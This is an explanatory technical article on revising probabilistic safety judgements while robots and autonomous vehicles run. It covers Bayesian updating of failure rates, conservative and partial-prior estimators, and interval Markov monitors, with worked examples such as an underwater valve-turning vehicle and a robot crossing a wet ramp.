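# Updating probabilistic safety judgements while a plan is being carried out

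## What a running system believes and what a safety check asks

Before an autonomous robot, driverless vehicle or software agent begins a task, engineers often build a model of the system and its surroundings and use it to calculate the probability that the task will end in harm. They let the task start if that probability is below a risk limit. The accuracy of the result depends on the numbers in the model, and some of these are guesses, such as how often a robot's foot slips, how often a sensor drops out or how quickly murky water clears. Once the task is under way, the system collects observations that can improve these guesses. Updating a safety judgement during execution means using those observations to update the model, recalculating the risk and deciding again whether to continue.

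Many of the techniques come from runtime verification, which checks a system's properties while it runs. Verification before launch relies on the model matching the real system. This assumption is fairly reasonable for conventional software but much less so for a robot in changing surroundings, so around 2009 software researchers began to keep the model in use after launch and revise it as data came in.

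### The loop

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, work through the case of an unmanned underwater vehicle that has to find a panel of valves and turn them. A separate planner supplies the vehicle's plan, the rule by which it chooses actions. Their model of the mission has six states, including searching for the panel, low visibility in muddy water, success and catastrophic failure, and a probability for each possible move between states. Before launch, a program called a model checker computes the probability of reaching a given state, such as success or catastrophic failure. In their simulated experiment, the next mission had a probability of success between 86% and 96%, and a probability of catastrophic failure between 0.08% and 0.16%. These results are ranges because the designers supplied ranges for most of the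 uncertain inputs.

Then the vehicle acts, say by searching at a certain speed, and observes whether the valves come into view, the water turns muddy, or nothing changes. A monitor, the component that watches the running system, adds this outcome to its data and updates the transition probabilities. An on-board verifier recomputes the chances of success and of catastrophic failure, then performs the safety check by comparing them with the mission's requirements. If the requirements still hold, the vehicle continues and repeats the loop with its next action. If they do not, it can restart with a repaired plan or abort.

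Before the mission, the designers want to know the mission risk, which is the probability of at least one unsafe event between the start and the end of the whole task. During the mission, the relevant quantity is the remaining risk, which is the probability of an unsafe event from now to the end, given everything observed so far. In the underwater case, the same formula gives both, and only the starting state differs. A vehicle that has already found the valves has less left to do, so its chance of finishing jumps.

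A robot has limited time and battery power for these calculations, so Zhao, Robu and colleagues do the demanding algebra before the mission. The model checker produces a formula in which the unknown probabilities remain as symbols, and during the mission the verifier only has to substitute current values. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) applies the same method to a robot that helps people dress. The robot learns transition probabilities during the task and puts them into expressions derived offline, without running a model checker on board.

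The verifier is also independent of the planner. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, require this independence on the basis of "defence in depth", the engineering principle of using multiple protective layers that do not share weaknesses. If the verifier used the planner's estimates, errors in them would carry over into the safety check.

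Some authors want a finer set of responses than "continue, change the plan or stop". Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, list five: act, revise, sense, defer or abstain. In one of their illustrations, a humanoid robot carrying a load over ground of uncertain friction can take the step, choose another route, probe the ground with its foot, wait once it has steadied itself, or abandon the step while keeping its balance. This is a conceptual proposal and not a tested system, but the example shows that stopping is an action with its own risk. A loaded robot halfway through a step may have to shift its support before it can safely stand still, and a check that treats stopping as free of danger ignores that risk.

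### State and parameter

A system in this loop is uncertain about both the state and the model parameters. The state is the situation at one moment, such as where the vehicle is and whether the water around it is clear, and it changes from step to step. A model parameter is a number that the usual model holds fixed for the whole mission, such as the probability that a vehicle in muddy water gets back to clear water at the next step.

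"Belief" is a technical term here. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a probability distribution over the possible states that summarises all actions and observations so far. The system revises it after each new action and observation. A system can hold a distribution over parameter values in the same way. Formally, the two kinds of uncertainty differ little, because given a finite list of candidate models, one can add a hidden component to the state that records which model is true, and treat the whole problem as uncertainty about the state.

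Keeping them apart is still useful in practice because evidence about one loses its value faster than evidence about the other. A position reading from ten minutes ago is nearly worthless to a vehicle that has moved since, but a slip from ten minutes ago is as informative about the slip probability as one that just happened, as long as that probability stays constant.

Mistakes about the state can also corrupt what the system learns about the parameters. Zhao, Robu and colleagues describe a vehicle that has entered muddy water without its sensors detecting the change. The software still has the vehicle's state as searching in clear water, so the vehicle keeps its normal search speed, at which it will never detect the valves. The monitor then records a series of uneventful search steps under the wrong state. Several parameters drift away from their expected values at the same time, which Zhao,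 Robu and colleagues propose to use as an alarm.

### Chance and ignorance

Even with perfect knowledge of state and parameters, the future would remain uncertain. Rushby, in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, distinguishes uncertainty "in the world" from uncertainty "about the world". These are usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. If a coin's probability of heads is known, nobody can predict exactly how many heads 100 tosses will give. Someone who does not know the coin's bias has a further uncertainty, which they can reduce by tossing it or by consulting the record of similar coins.

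Badings and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a car. If the driver presses the accelerator with the same force twice, the car will not reach exactly the same speed, because chance enters through many small effects that no one can track. If all one knows about the car's mass is that it lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, the uncertainty comes from ignorance, and weighing the car would remove it. They also describe a mixed case, which matters most for safety judgements, where the outcome of each step is a matter of chance and the system does not know the probabilities.

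The boundary between aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warn that neither notion is absolute and that a change of context can turn one into the other. For example, if designers add a sensor to a walking robot that measures the depth of water under its feet, the robot can find out part of what they had treated as chance.

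More data does not always reduce ignorance. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small example. All the data come from one region, where each outcome is a fair coin flip, but the prediction concerns another region, where a hidden bit determines the outcome. Even a million observations from the first region give no information about the bit, while a single observation from the second reveals it. Similarly, if grip on dry metal has no bearing on grip on wet metal, a robot could cross dry metal any number of times and still have to step on a wet ramp to learn anything about its grip there.

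### Bayes' rule on a wet ramp

Suppose a robot has to cross a wet ramp 20 times. On each crossing it slips with probability p, independently of the other crossings. To keep the example simple, assume the robot recovers from each slip and can continue, so it can learn from slips within one mission. A robot can rarely learn from catastrophic failures in this way because, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out, engineers normally redesign the robot after one, and the old failure data no longer apply.

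The robot's position on the ramp is part of the state, while p is a model parameter whose value is unknown. Even if p were known, whether the robot slips on the next crossing would still be a matter of chance. Calculating the mission risk from p also requires accounting for all 20 crossings and defining what counts as harm.

Bayes' rule governs how a belief about p should change. The prior is the probability given to each value of p before the observations, and the posterior is the probability given to it afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the observations are if that value is true. In words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In symbols, with θ for the parameter and D for the data:

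P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the numerator summed over all values of θ, or integrated if θ is continuous. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

To illustrate the rule, suppose that p is either 1% or 5%, and that the designers give these values prior probabilities of 90% and 10%. The robot makes two clean crossings. A clean crossing is almost equally likely under both values (99% against 95%), so the probability that p is 5% only falls from 10% to 9.3%. On the third crossing the robot slips. A slip is five times as likely if p is 5%, so the probability of that value rises to about 34%. When an event is rare, one occurrence changes the probabilities much more than one step without it.

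In reality p could be any number between 0 and 1, so the prior has to be a curve. The usual choice for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Its height at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). The designers of the ramp robot choose Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%. Two clean crossings followed by a slip have likelihood (1 − p)²p. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives a curve proportional to p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is again a Beta distribution, Beta(2, 101). Its mean is 2/103, or about 1.9%.

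| Moment | Belief about p | Mean of p | Probability that p is above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first crossing | Beta(1, 99) | 1.00% | 13.5% |
| After a clean crossing | Beta(1, 100) | 0.99% | 13.3% |
| After a second clean crossing | Beta(1, 101) | 0.98% | 13.0% |
| After a slip | Beta(2, 101) | 1.94% | 39.3% |

The robot updates its belief by adding one to the first number after each slip and one to the second after each clean crossing. The order of events doesn't matter, and each posterior becomes the prior for the next crossing, so the robot only has to store two numbers.

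The starting values act as counts too. Beta(1, 99) is equivalent to 100 imaginary crossings with one slip, which statisticians call pseudo-counts. Zhao, Robu and colleagues write the posterior mean as an average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, weighted by the imaginary and real sample sizes. For the ramp, that is 100/103 of 1% plus 3/103 of one third, which again comes to 1.9%. Poole and Mackworth explain in their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* why the imaginary data are useful. Raw frequency alone would put the slip probability at zero after two clean crossings, treating a slip as impossible on no real evidence, and then at 33% after the slip on the third.

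The larger the sum of the two numbers, therefore, the less the same data change the prior mean. If the designers had kept the mean of 1% but given it the weight of only 10 crossings, the same three observations would have raised the mean to 8.5%. With the weight of 1,000 crossings, they would have raised it to only 1.1%. All three priors start with the same estimate of p, so a safety check that used only that estimate before the start could not distinguish between them.

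The robot has 17 crossings left, and its estimate of p is nearly twice the one that justified starting. Whether it should continue depends partly on how much so few observations can establish about p when the prior outweighs them by 100 to 3. It also depends on how running the check after every crossing affects a guarantee. A rule that halted the robot whenever the mean of p passed 1.5% would be triggered by any single slip, and a robot whose true slip probability was exactly the 1% its designers assumed would still slip at least once in about 18% of its missions. Finally, it depends on how long the estimate stays accurate, since the ramp may dry out or ice over between crossings while the robot's stored estimate remains Beta(2, 101).

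## Turning observations into a posterior over model parameters

The example of the robot on the wet ramp has one unknown parameter, and each crossing has only two possible outcomes. Most mission models have several unknown parameters, and a single event usually provides evidence about one or two of them. The software therefore has to match each event to the relevant parameters before it can apply Bayes' rule.

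### From event to parameter

The underwater vehicle's mission model is a Markov model, so the next move depends only on the vehicle's current state, not on how it got there. The software can therefore estimate the probabilities of the moves out of each state separately. For every move, the monitor logs the state the vehicle left, the action it was taking and the state it entered.

The monitor has to log the action because the same state can have different probabilities under different actions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues gave their simulated vehicle a 5% chance per step of finding the valves at one search speed and a 3% chance at the other, so a step at one speed is evidence only about the probabilities for that speed. If the model runs in continuous time, the monitor also has to log how long the system stayed in each state, since two failures in an hour suggest a much higher failure rate than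 two in a week.

| Logged data | Parameter | Likelihood | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k slips in n crossings | Slip probability p | pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ | Slips and clean crossings |
| n₁, n₂ and n₃ moves from one state to three possible next states | Probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of those moves | p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × p₃^n₃ | One count per next state |
| n events in time t | Rate λ | (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n! | Events and time |
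| No event in time t | Rate λ | e^(−λt) | Time |

Designers also decide which situations share a parameter. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues simulated a vehicle that cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, they used a single rate of failed cleaning for all the chains because the chains lie in the same area. A failure at one chain then raises the expected failure rate at the others. If one chain were much more overgrown than the rest, its results would distort the failure rate estimated for the others.

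### Updating a rate

Suppose a sensor drops out at a constant rate, with λ dropouts expected per unit of time. The Poisson formula gives the probability of n dropouts in time t as (λt)ⁿe^(−λt)/n!. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues combine this formula with the usual prior for a rate, the Gamma distribution. Its density at λ is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ), and its mean is α/β.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a curve proportional to λ^(α+n−1)e^(−(β+t)λ). This is another Gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + t in place of β. A prior is "conjugate" to the likelihood when the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, as is also true of the Beta prior for the ramp. The software adds the number of new events to the stored value of α and the new time to the stored value of β.

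The update is easier to read with t₀ for β and λ₀ for the prior mean. The new mean is then

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

so the prior counts as t₀ hours of imaginary operation at the rate λ₀. Say the designers expect 0.02 dropouts an hour and give this estimate the weight of 100 hours, which amounts to two imaginary dropouts. The vehicle then runs for 50 hours and has three real ones. The new estimate is (2 + 3)/(100 + 50), or 0.033 an hour, which lies between the prior estimate of 0.02 and the observed 0.06. If the next ten hours pass without a dropout, the estimate falls to 5/160, or 0.031. Quiet time is evidence too, and a monitor that logged only the dropouts would overestimate the rate.

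### Updating several probabilities at once

A vehicle searching for valves may find them, run into muddy water or carry on searching. The three probabilities must add up to one, so evidence for one outcome is evidence against the others. The usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It has one pseudo-count per outcome, and each observation adds one to the count of the outcome that occurred.

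The simulated data of Zhao, Robu and colleagues show the arithmetic. Over 49 missions the vehicle took 1,566 search steps at one of its two speeds. Take a prior worth 200 steps that expects 5% of them to find the valves and 25% to end in muddy water. (This prior is made up for the example.)

| Outcome of a search step | Prior count | Observed | Posterior count | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
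| Still searching | 140 | 1,180 | 1,320 | 74.7% |
| Valves found | 10 | 85 | 95 | 5.4% |
| Muddy water | 50 | 301 | 351 | 19.9% |

The values in the simulator were 75%, 5% and 20%. With so many observations, the prior makes little difference, but the vehicle might take only a few dozen such steps in one mission. Zhao, Robu and colleagues therefore use the posterior from earlier missions as the prior for the current one.

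These updates give old and new events equal weight, although some variants give recent data more. They also assume that the system's state is known. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues contrast their method with verification based on hidden Markov models, in which the state is hidden but the probabilities are known. They wanted to combine the two but knew of no way to verify continuous-time hidden Markov models.

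### When no simple formula exists

Many parameters cannot be estimated by counting events. A vehicle's drag coefficient, for instance, affects its speed, so the software has to infer it from noisy speed readings. A common solution is to add the parameter to the state and estimate the whole state with a filter.

A Kalman filter stores a best estimate and a variance for each quantity, and how the errors in different quantities are related. When a measurement arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the value the measurement implies. Suppose the drag estimate is 1.0 with a variance of 0.04, and a speed reading implies a drag of 1.3 with a variance of 0.12. The filter moves the estimate by 0.04/(0.04 + 0.12), or a quarter of the gap, to 1.075, and the variance drops to 0.03. This is exact Bayesian updating if all relationships are linear and all errors follow a bell curve.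 An unknown parameter usually multiplies another unknown, which makes the relationship nonlinear, so engineers use approximations such as the extended Kalman filter.

A particle filter makes fewer assumptions. It stores perhaps 1,000 candidate values and multiplies the weight of each by the likelihood of every new measurement. From time to time it draws a new set of 1,000, in which candidates with high weights appear several times and those with low weights disappear. Because this step only copies existing values, a constant parameter can end up with only a few distinct candidates, so practitioners usually add a little noise to the copies. Rare dangers are difficult for this method because, if the candidates with a high slip probability disappear during a period without slips, later slips cannot bring them back unless the noise happens to recreate them.

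### Events that have never occurred

A safety check is mostly concerned with catastrophic failures, and the monitor has usually never recorded one. With no events, the Poisson likelihood shrinks to e^(−λt), which is the probability of getting through time t without a failure. For 1,000 clean hours it gives:

| Failures per hour | Probability of 1,000 clean hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99.99% |
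| 10⁻⁴ | 90.5% |
| 10⁻³ | 36.8% |
| 10⁻² | 0.005% |

The clean record practically rules out a rate of one failure every 100 hours. It lowers the odds of one failure every 1,000 hours, relative to no failures at all, by a factor of 2.7. But it barely distinguishes one failure every ten million hours from none. Lowering the odds of that rate by the same factor would take ten million clean hours, or more than 1,100 years.

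For very low rates, the posterior depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose two engineers both expect 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, but one gives this estimate the weight of 100 hours of observation and the other the weight of 10,000. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the Gamma update gives them 9 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour. The engineer who was less confident in the original estimate now has the lower one, because failure-free hours reduce the estimate faster when the prior is weak.

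Zhao, Robu and colleagues object to choosing a prior curve for convenience, because safety-critical systems have few failures or none, and the choice matters much more than it would with plenty of failure data. They instead use conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software. The assessor states only one probability, θ, that catastrophic failure from a given unsafe state is impossible. The method then finds the prior that is consistent with this statement and gives the highest posterior mean.

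That worst prior puts θ on zero and everything else on a single failure probability q. A large q would be hard to reconcile with the clean record, while a tiny q would add little risk, so the worst value lies in between, at roughly one in n + 1 after n clean moves out of the unsafe state. The posterior mean can then be no higher than

(1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

With θ at 90%, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ after 100 clean moves and 4 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000. In the valve-turning simulation, the bound was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ after 49 missions, about three times the simulator's true value of 10⁻⁵.

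The bound is conservative about everything except θ. An assessor who is only 50% sure that failure is impossible gets a bound nine times as high from the same data. Since no realistic amount of testing can show that a failure is impossible, θ has to come from an argument about how the system was designed and built.

### Partial priors

The 2023 paper by Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues extends this idea to rates and gives both lower and upper bounds. Experts divide the possible rates into two or more bands and give a probability for each. They might be 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴ per hour and leave 10% for anything higher. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, because it doesn't specify how the probability is spread within each band. The estimator, BIPP (Bayesian inference using partial priors), finds the lowest and highest posterior means among all of them.

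In this example the lower end is always zero, because one permitted prior puts the 90% on a rate of zero and the rest on rates so high that the clean record rules them out. The paper's simplified formula gives an upper end of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ after 100 clean hours, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000.

After that the upper limit stops falling, because another permitted prior puts the whole 90% on exactly 10⁻⁴ and nothing on any lower rate. A clean record cannot give probability to rates that started with none. If the mission requires a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, more clean hours will not help. The experts have to commit to a narrower band, using evidence from elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, the upper limit also soon levelled off for the rest of the mission when the experts' bands were high relative to the mission's length.

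The estimator also handles desirable events that happen at most once, such as finishing a difficult task. Each minute of work without success is evidence that the success rate is low. For these events, the cautious estimate is the lower end of the range, so an upper bound alone would not be enough.

### Sets of priors

Experts disagree about the prior for some events that occur often enough to count. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues handle these events with IPSP (imprecise probability with sets of priors), which keeps the Gamma formula but accepts ranges for the prior rate λ₀ and its weight t₀. It returns the lowest and highest results that values in those ranges can produce.

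Suppose experts put the dropout rate between 0.01 and 0.03 an hour and give their estimates the weight of 50 to 200 hours. The next 100 hours might go as expected or very badly:

| Dropouts in 100 hours | Observed rate | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (prior only) | – | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.037 |

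The interval shrinks after two dropouts, which fit the experts' range, but after ten, which contradict it, the interval becomes wider than it was before any data arrived. It widens because how far the estimate should move depends on how much weight the prior deserves, and the experts never settled that. Statisticians call this kind of contradiction prior-data conflict. The ordinary Gamma update doesn't show this conflict, because it returns a single compromise figure whether or not the data fit the prior.

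The version for transition probabilities behaves the same way. In the 50th valve-turning mission, the intervals for success and catastrophic failure widened over the first 100 steps, partly because the vehicle had gone unusually long without finding the valves at one of its speeds. It found them on step 101, and the intervals narrowed. All 50 missions used the same underlying probabilities, so the long search was just bad luck. An alarm that reacted to every widening interval would often go off for no reason.

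Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues ran the estimator with priors that conflicted with the data, using ranges that lay entirely above or below the true rate. The estimates approached the true rate fairly easily when the priors were lightly weighted, but needed many more observations when they were heavily weighted.

These ranges show how far the posterior mean depends on the choice of prior, but they leave out the uncertainty within each posterior. If all the experts in the earlier sensor example had agreed on 0.02 dropouts an hour with the weight of 100 hours, the range after three dropouts in 50 hours would be a single point, 0.033, but the Gamma posterior would still have a 95% interval from about 0.011 to 0.068. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues describe the partial-prior ranges as robust in the sense that they contain the true rate. This can be relied on only if the experts' statements are sound,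 since a narrow range may mean only that the experts agree.

### Six chains and a 5% limit

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues tried both estimators on the simulated chain-cleaning mission. The vehicle inspects six mooring chains and, where marine growth hides the surface, can clean them with a water jet. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail, or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the vehicle. Failed attempts can recur, so the sets-of-priors estimator estimates their rate. Successful cleaning and catastrophic damage happen at most once, so the partial-priors estimator estimates their rates.

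The vehicle has to keep the probability of damage at or below 5% and the expected energy use within what is left in the battery. Subject to those limits, it should clean as many chains as possible. A plan, or "configuration", lists which of the remaining chains to clean and which to skip. The vehicle updates its rates and verifies the configurations again at every cleaning attempt, applying the 5% limit afresh each time. It only has to check configurations that include the current chain, because it skips the chain if none of them passes. At chain 3 there were eight:

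| Attempt at chain 3 | Configurations that passed | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 1, which cleans the most chains | Failed |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 3, at random from three that tied | Failed |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 5, which cleans the most chains | Succeeded |

The vehicle had less energy after every failure, and the configurations eliminated here did not meet the energy requirement. By the time the vehicle was cleaning the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

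The supplement describes another case in which the damage limit stopped the vehicle. The range for the probability of avoiding damage widened after each failed attempt. It stayed above the required 95% for three attempts but extended below it on the fourth, when no configuration met the requirement and the vehicle skipped the chain.

The safety judgement got worse even though the vehicle had damaged nothing and every attempt had added to its clean record. The failed attempts had also lowered the estimated rate of successful cleaning, and that estimate fell much faster than the estimated rate of damage. This raised the expected time needed at a chain, and so the expected exposure to damage there.

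The prior for damage also had a large influence. The experts put about 88% of their probability on rates up to roughly 10⁻⁸ per unit of time, 10% on rates between that and roughly 10⁻⁷, and the remaining 1% or 2% on anything higher, with no upper limit. With 2% in that last band, the upper estimate after 100 units of time without damage is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, some 750 times the 10⁻⁷ below which the experts had put 98% of their probability. In a short mission, the upper estimate therefore comes almost entirely from the small probability that the experts assigned to the band with no limit.

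In ten timed runs, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues found that updating the rates took almost no time. The model checker accounted for nearly all the computing time because it has to analyse every configuration. Six chains allow 64 combinations of cleaning and skipping, and the number halves with each chain the vehicle passes, so checks were slowest at the start. The researchers considered the delay reasonable for this mission. The same growth would be a serious problem for longer missions, since 20 chains would allow more than a million combinations. The researchers also warn that the estimators would need more computation if there were more unknown parameters.

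### Hazards that the system avoids

In the likelihood e^(−λt), t is only the time during which the event could have happened. For damage during cleaning, this is the time spent cleaning. A vehicle might spend 1,000 hours at sea without damage, but only ten of them cleaning with its water jet. If damage occurs at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour of cleaning, the probability of no damage in ten hours is 99%, so the record is almost no evidence against that rate. Counting all 1,000 hours would lower the probability to 37% and make the vehicle look much safer than the evidence supports.

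A safety rule that keeps a system away from a hazard also prevents it from collecting evidence about that hazard. When a vehicle skips a chain, t does not increase and the posterior for damage does not change. Rules that restrict actions have the same effect. In the valve-turning model, the vehicle always slows down in muddy water, so it never learns how it would perform there at normal speed.

When a system underestimates the risk of an action, it keeps taking the action, and the data will eventually correct the estimate, possibly through an accident. An overestimate can last indefinitely because the system stops taking the action and so stops collecting the data that would correct it. A long record of safe operation under a cautious rule therefore shows that the system was safe under that rule, but does not support relaxing it.

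Learning more requires exposing the robot to possible failure where a failure would do little harm, for example in a test tank or at reduced power. The results apply to the mission only if the designers can justify using the same parameter for the test and the mission. Otherwise the robot is like one that has crossed only dry metal and has to predict how it will do on wet metal.

### Learning about components from whole missions

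Engineers can also learn about a parameter indirectly. For example, they may know how often a robot completes its task without having recorded how often each step fails. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters for Quantitative Verification* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) presents EPIK, a method that uses data on the whole task to infer the parameters of its steps. EPIK runs before the mission and produces priors that a runtime estimator can then update.

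One of their examples is a fruit-picking robot. It gets into position successfully 90% of the time, and then its attempt to pick the fruit fails with an unknown probability x. After a failed pick, it goes back and tries again with an unknown probability y. Otherwise it gives up. The probability of eventually picking the fruit is

0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

Suppose that past missions succeeded 80% of the time. The formula gives this rate if picks fail 11% of the time and the robot never retries, but also if picks fail 56% of the time and the robot always retries. We cannot tell from the success rate alone whether the robot rarely fails a pick or often fails and retries.

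Observing the average time as well helps distinguish the competent robot from the clumsy one. With the operation times in the example, the competent robot would need 3.1 seconds on average and the clumsy one 8.6. If the experts report an average of 4.75 seconds, the two equations have one solution, in which picks fail about 32% of the time and the robot retries after about 81% of failures.

Experts' knowledge is less exact, so EPIK works with distributions. In the example, the 80% success rate comes from about 200 missions, so it is represented as a Beta distribution weighted by that number of missions. An evolutionary search then looks for priors on x and y that would produce distributions of success and duration close to the experts'. Usually several candidates are about equally good, with some fitting the success rate better and others the duration. Gerasimou and Zhao keep all of them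 as admissible priors and do not claim that any one is correct. Engineers can then pick a cautious candidate, such as the one that predicts the highest energy use.

In a controlled test with one unknown parameter, the method's average predictions came within 0.004 of the values calculated directly. The fit was looser with two or three unknown parameters. When the experts' statements about success and duration contradicted each other, the search found no good match. This failure can alert engineers to the contradiction before they use the priors.

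However, whole missions give only weak evidence about single steps. In one version of the example, only the retry probability was unknown. The experts' statements had the weight of 200 missions, but the priors that EPIK found for the retry probability had the weight of only about 10 to 14 observed retry decisions, because success does not depend much on retrying. If picks fail 32% of the time, raising the retry probability from 70% to 90% raises the success rate only from about 77% to 83%.

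Gerasimou and Zhao stress that the results hold only if the experts' figures and the model's structure are right. If the robot can fail in a way the model leaves out, the search will still look for values of x and y that reproduce the 80%. It will then attribute failures to the picking arm or the retry rule when neither caused them, and the robot will start its next mission with that mistake in its prior.

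## From a posterior to a probability of harm

The safety check uses a single number, the probability of harm over the remaining crossings, to decide whether the robot on the wet ramp should continue. The software has to compute that number from the posterior over the slip probability p. It can insert the mean of p into the risk formula, average the risk over the posterior, or take the highest risk among the values of p that are still plausible.

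### Three answers for one ramp

Count any slip as harm, even though the robot recovers and can carry on. For a known p, the probability of at least one slip in 20 crossings is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. Inserting the 1% mean of the designers' prior, Beta(1, 99), gives a mission risk of

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

To average instead, the software calculates the risk for every value of p and weights each result by the probability of that value. With a Beta(1, b) distribution, the average probability of n clean crossings is b/(b + n), so the mission risk is

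1 − 99/119 = 16.8%

The two figures differ because the same unknown p applies to every crossing. Under this prior, the first crossing is clean with probability 99/100. Each clean crossing is slight evidence that p is low, so it raises the probability that the next is clean, to 100/101 for the second, 101/102 for the third, and so on up to 118/119 for the twentieth. Multiplying these 20 fractions cancels everything except 99/119. Inserting the mean uses 99/100 for every crossing, which ignores what the robot learns about the ramp from each clean one.

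Both methods give the same expected number of slips, 0.2 per mission. But if p varies from ramp to ramp, the slips cluster on the slippery ramps, where one mission may have several. This makes a mission less likely to have any slips but more likely to have several. Inserting the mean therefore overestimates the risk if one slip is enough to cause harm, but can underestimate it if harm requires more than one. If harm required two slips, perhaps because the first only damaged the robot's foot, inserting the mean would give a risk of 1.7%, while averaging would give 2.7%.

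The average is the right figure for someone who trusts the prior. Across many ramps whose slip probabilities follow Beta(1, 99), 16.8% of missions would include a slip. The risk on any one ramp may be very different, and would be 64% if that ramp's slip probability were 5%.

For the worst case, the designers have to decide which values of p are plausible. If they keep the lowest values that together have 95% of the probability, the highest plausible value before the mission starts is 2.98%. A robot with that slip probability would have a mission risk of 45.4%.

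| Moment | Crossings left | Mean inserted | Averaged | Worst case (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 20 | 18.2% | 16.8% | 45.4% |
| After three clean crossings | 17 | 15.3% | 14.3% | 39.3% |
| After two clean crossings and a slip | 17 | 28.3% | 26.6% | 54.8% |

A robot that averages may start under a 20% risk limit. A slip on the third crossing raises its remaining risk to 26.6%, so the check stops it. Three clean crossings lower the remaining risk to 14.3%, mainly because fewer crossings are left. Under the original prior, the risk for the 17 remaining crossings would be 14.7%, so the evidence from the clean crossings accounts for only 0.4 percentage points of the fall.

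A robot that uses the worst case may not start, since it would first need 170 clean test crossings on the same ramp. But passing the check would support the stronger claim that the true mission risk has at least a 95% probability of being below 20%.

Averaging also has an odd property that makes using the worst case more attractive. The next table shows it by keeping the prior mean at 1% and changing only the number of imaginary crossings the prior is based on.

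| Weight of the prior | Averaged risk at the start | Averaged risk after a slip on the third crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 crossings | 10.7% | 62.2% |
| 100 crossings | 16.8% | 26.6% |
| 1,000 crossings | 18.1% | 17.0% |

The mission looks safer at the start when the designers know less about the ramp. A weak prior with a mean of 1% puts most of its probability on values near zero and a little on much larger ones. The larger values hardly affect the initial estimate, but they dominate it after a single slip. With the strongest prior, the robot would stay under the 20% limit after the slip and continue.

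### Interval models and partly hidden states

On the ramp, a higher p always means a higher risk, so the worst case is at the top of the plausible range. The worst case is harder to find in a model with several states, because raising the probability of one transition out of a state lowers the probabilities of the others. An interval Markov model gives each transition probability a range, such as one from the interval estimators in the previous section. An algorithm searches for the permitted combination with the highest probability of harm.

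*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) applies this to monitors that cannot observe the state directly. In one example, an autonomous plane approaches a runway on which ground vehicles are moving. The plane's cameras give noisy readings of the vehicles' positions, and the monitor has to estimate the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps.

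If the monitor had exact transition and sensor probabilities, it could use an ordinary hidden Markov model to calculate how probable each arrangement of vehicles is given the readings so far. It would then find the risk of a collision from each arrangement and average these risks, weighted by the arrangements' probabilities. The interval monitor returns the highest risk that any hidden Markov model within the ranges would give. To find this maximum, the algorithm copies the states for each time step, treats the choice of probabilities at each state as a decision, and solves for the decisions that maximise the risk. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of readings.

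Skurka and colleagues prove that this monitor never reports a lower risk than the exact model would, as long as the exact model lies within the ranges. They learn the ranges from simulated runs before deployment, so readings during operation change the belief about the state but not the parameters.

Situations that rarely occur in the simulations keep wide ranges. To narrow them, the researchers calculate the highest and lowest risk for sample sequences of readings, then run more simulations around the sequences where the two differ widely. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. In another, it made little difference.

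They also compared the interval monitor with an ordinary hidden Markov model fitted to the observed frequencies. In a simulation of one robot tracking another, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small. However, in a benchmark that they designed to include very rarely visited states, the ordinary model sometimes rated high-risk sequences as low-risk.

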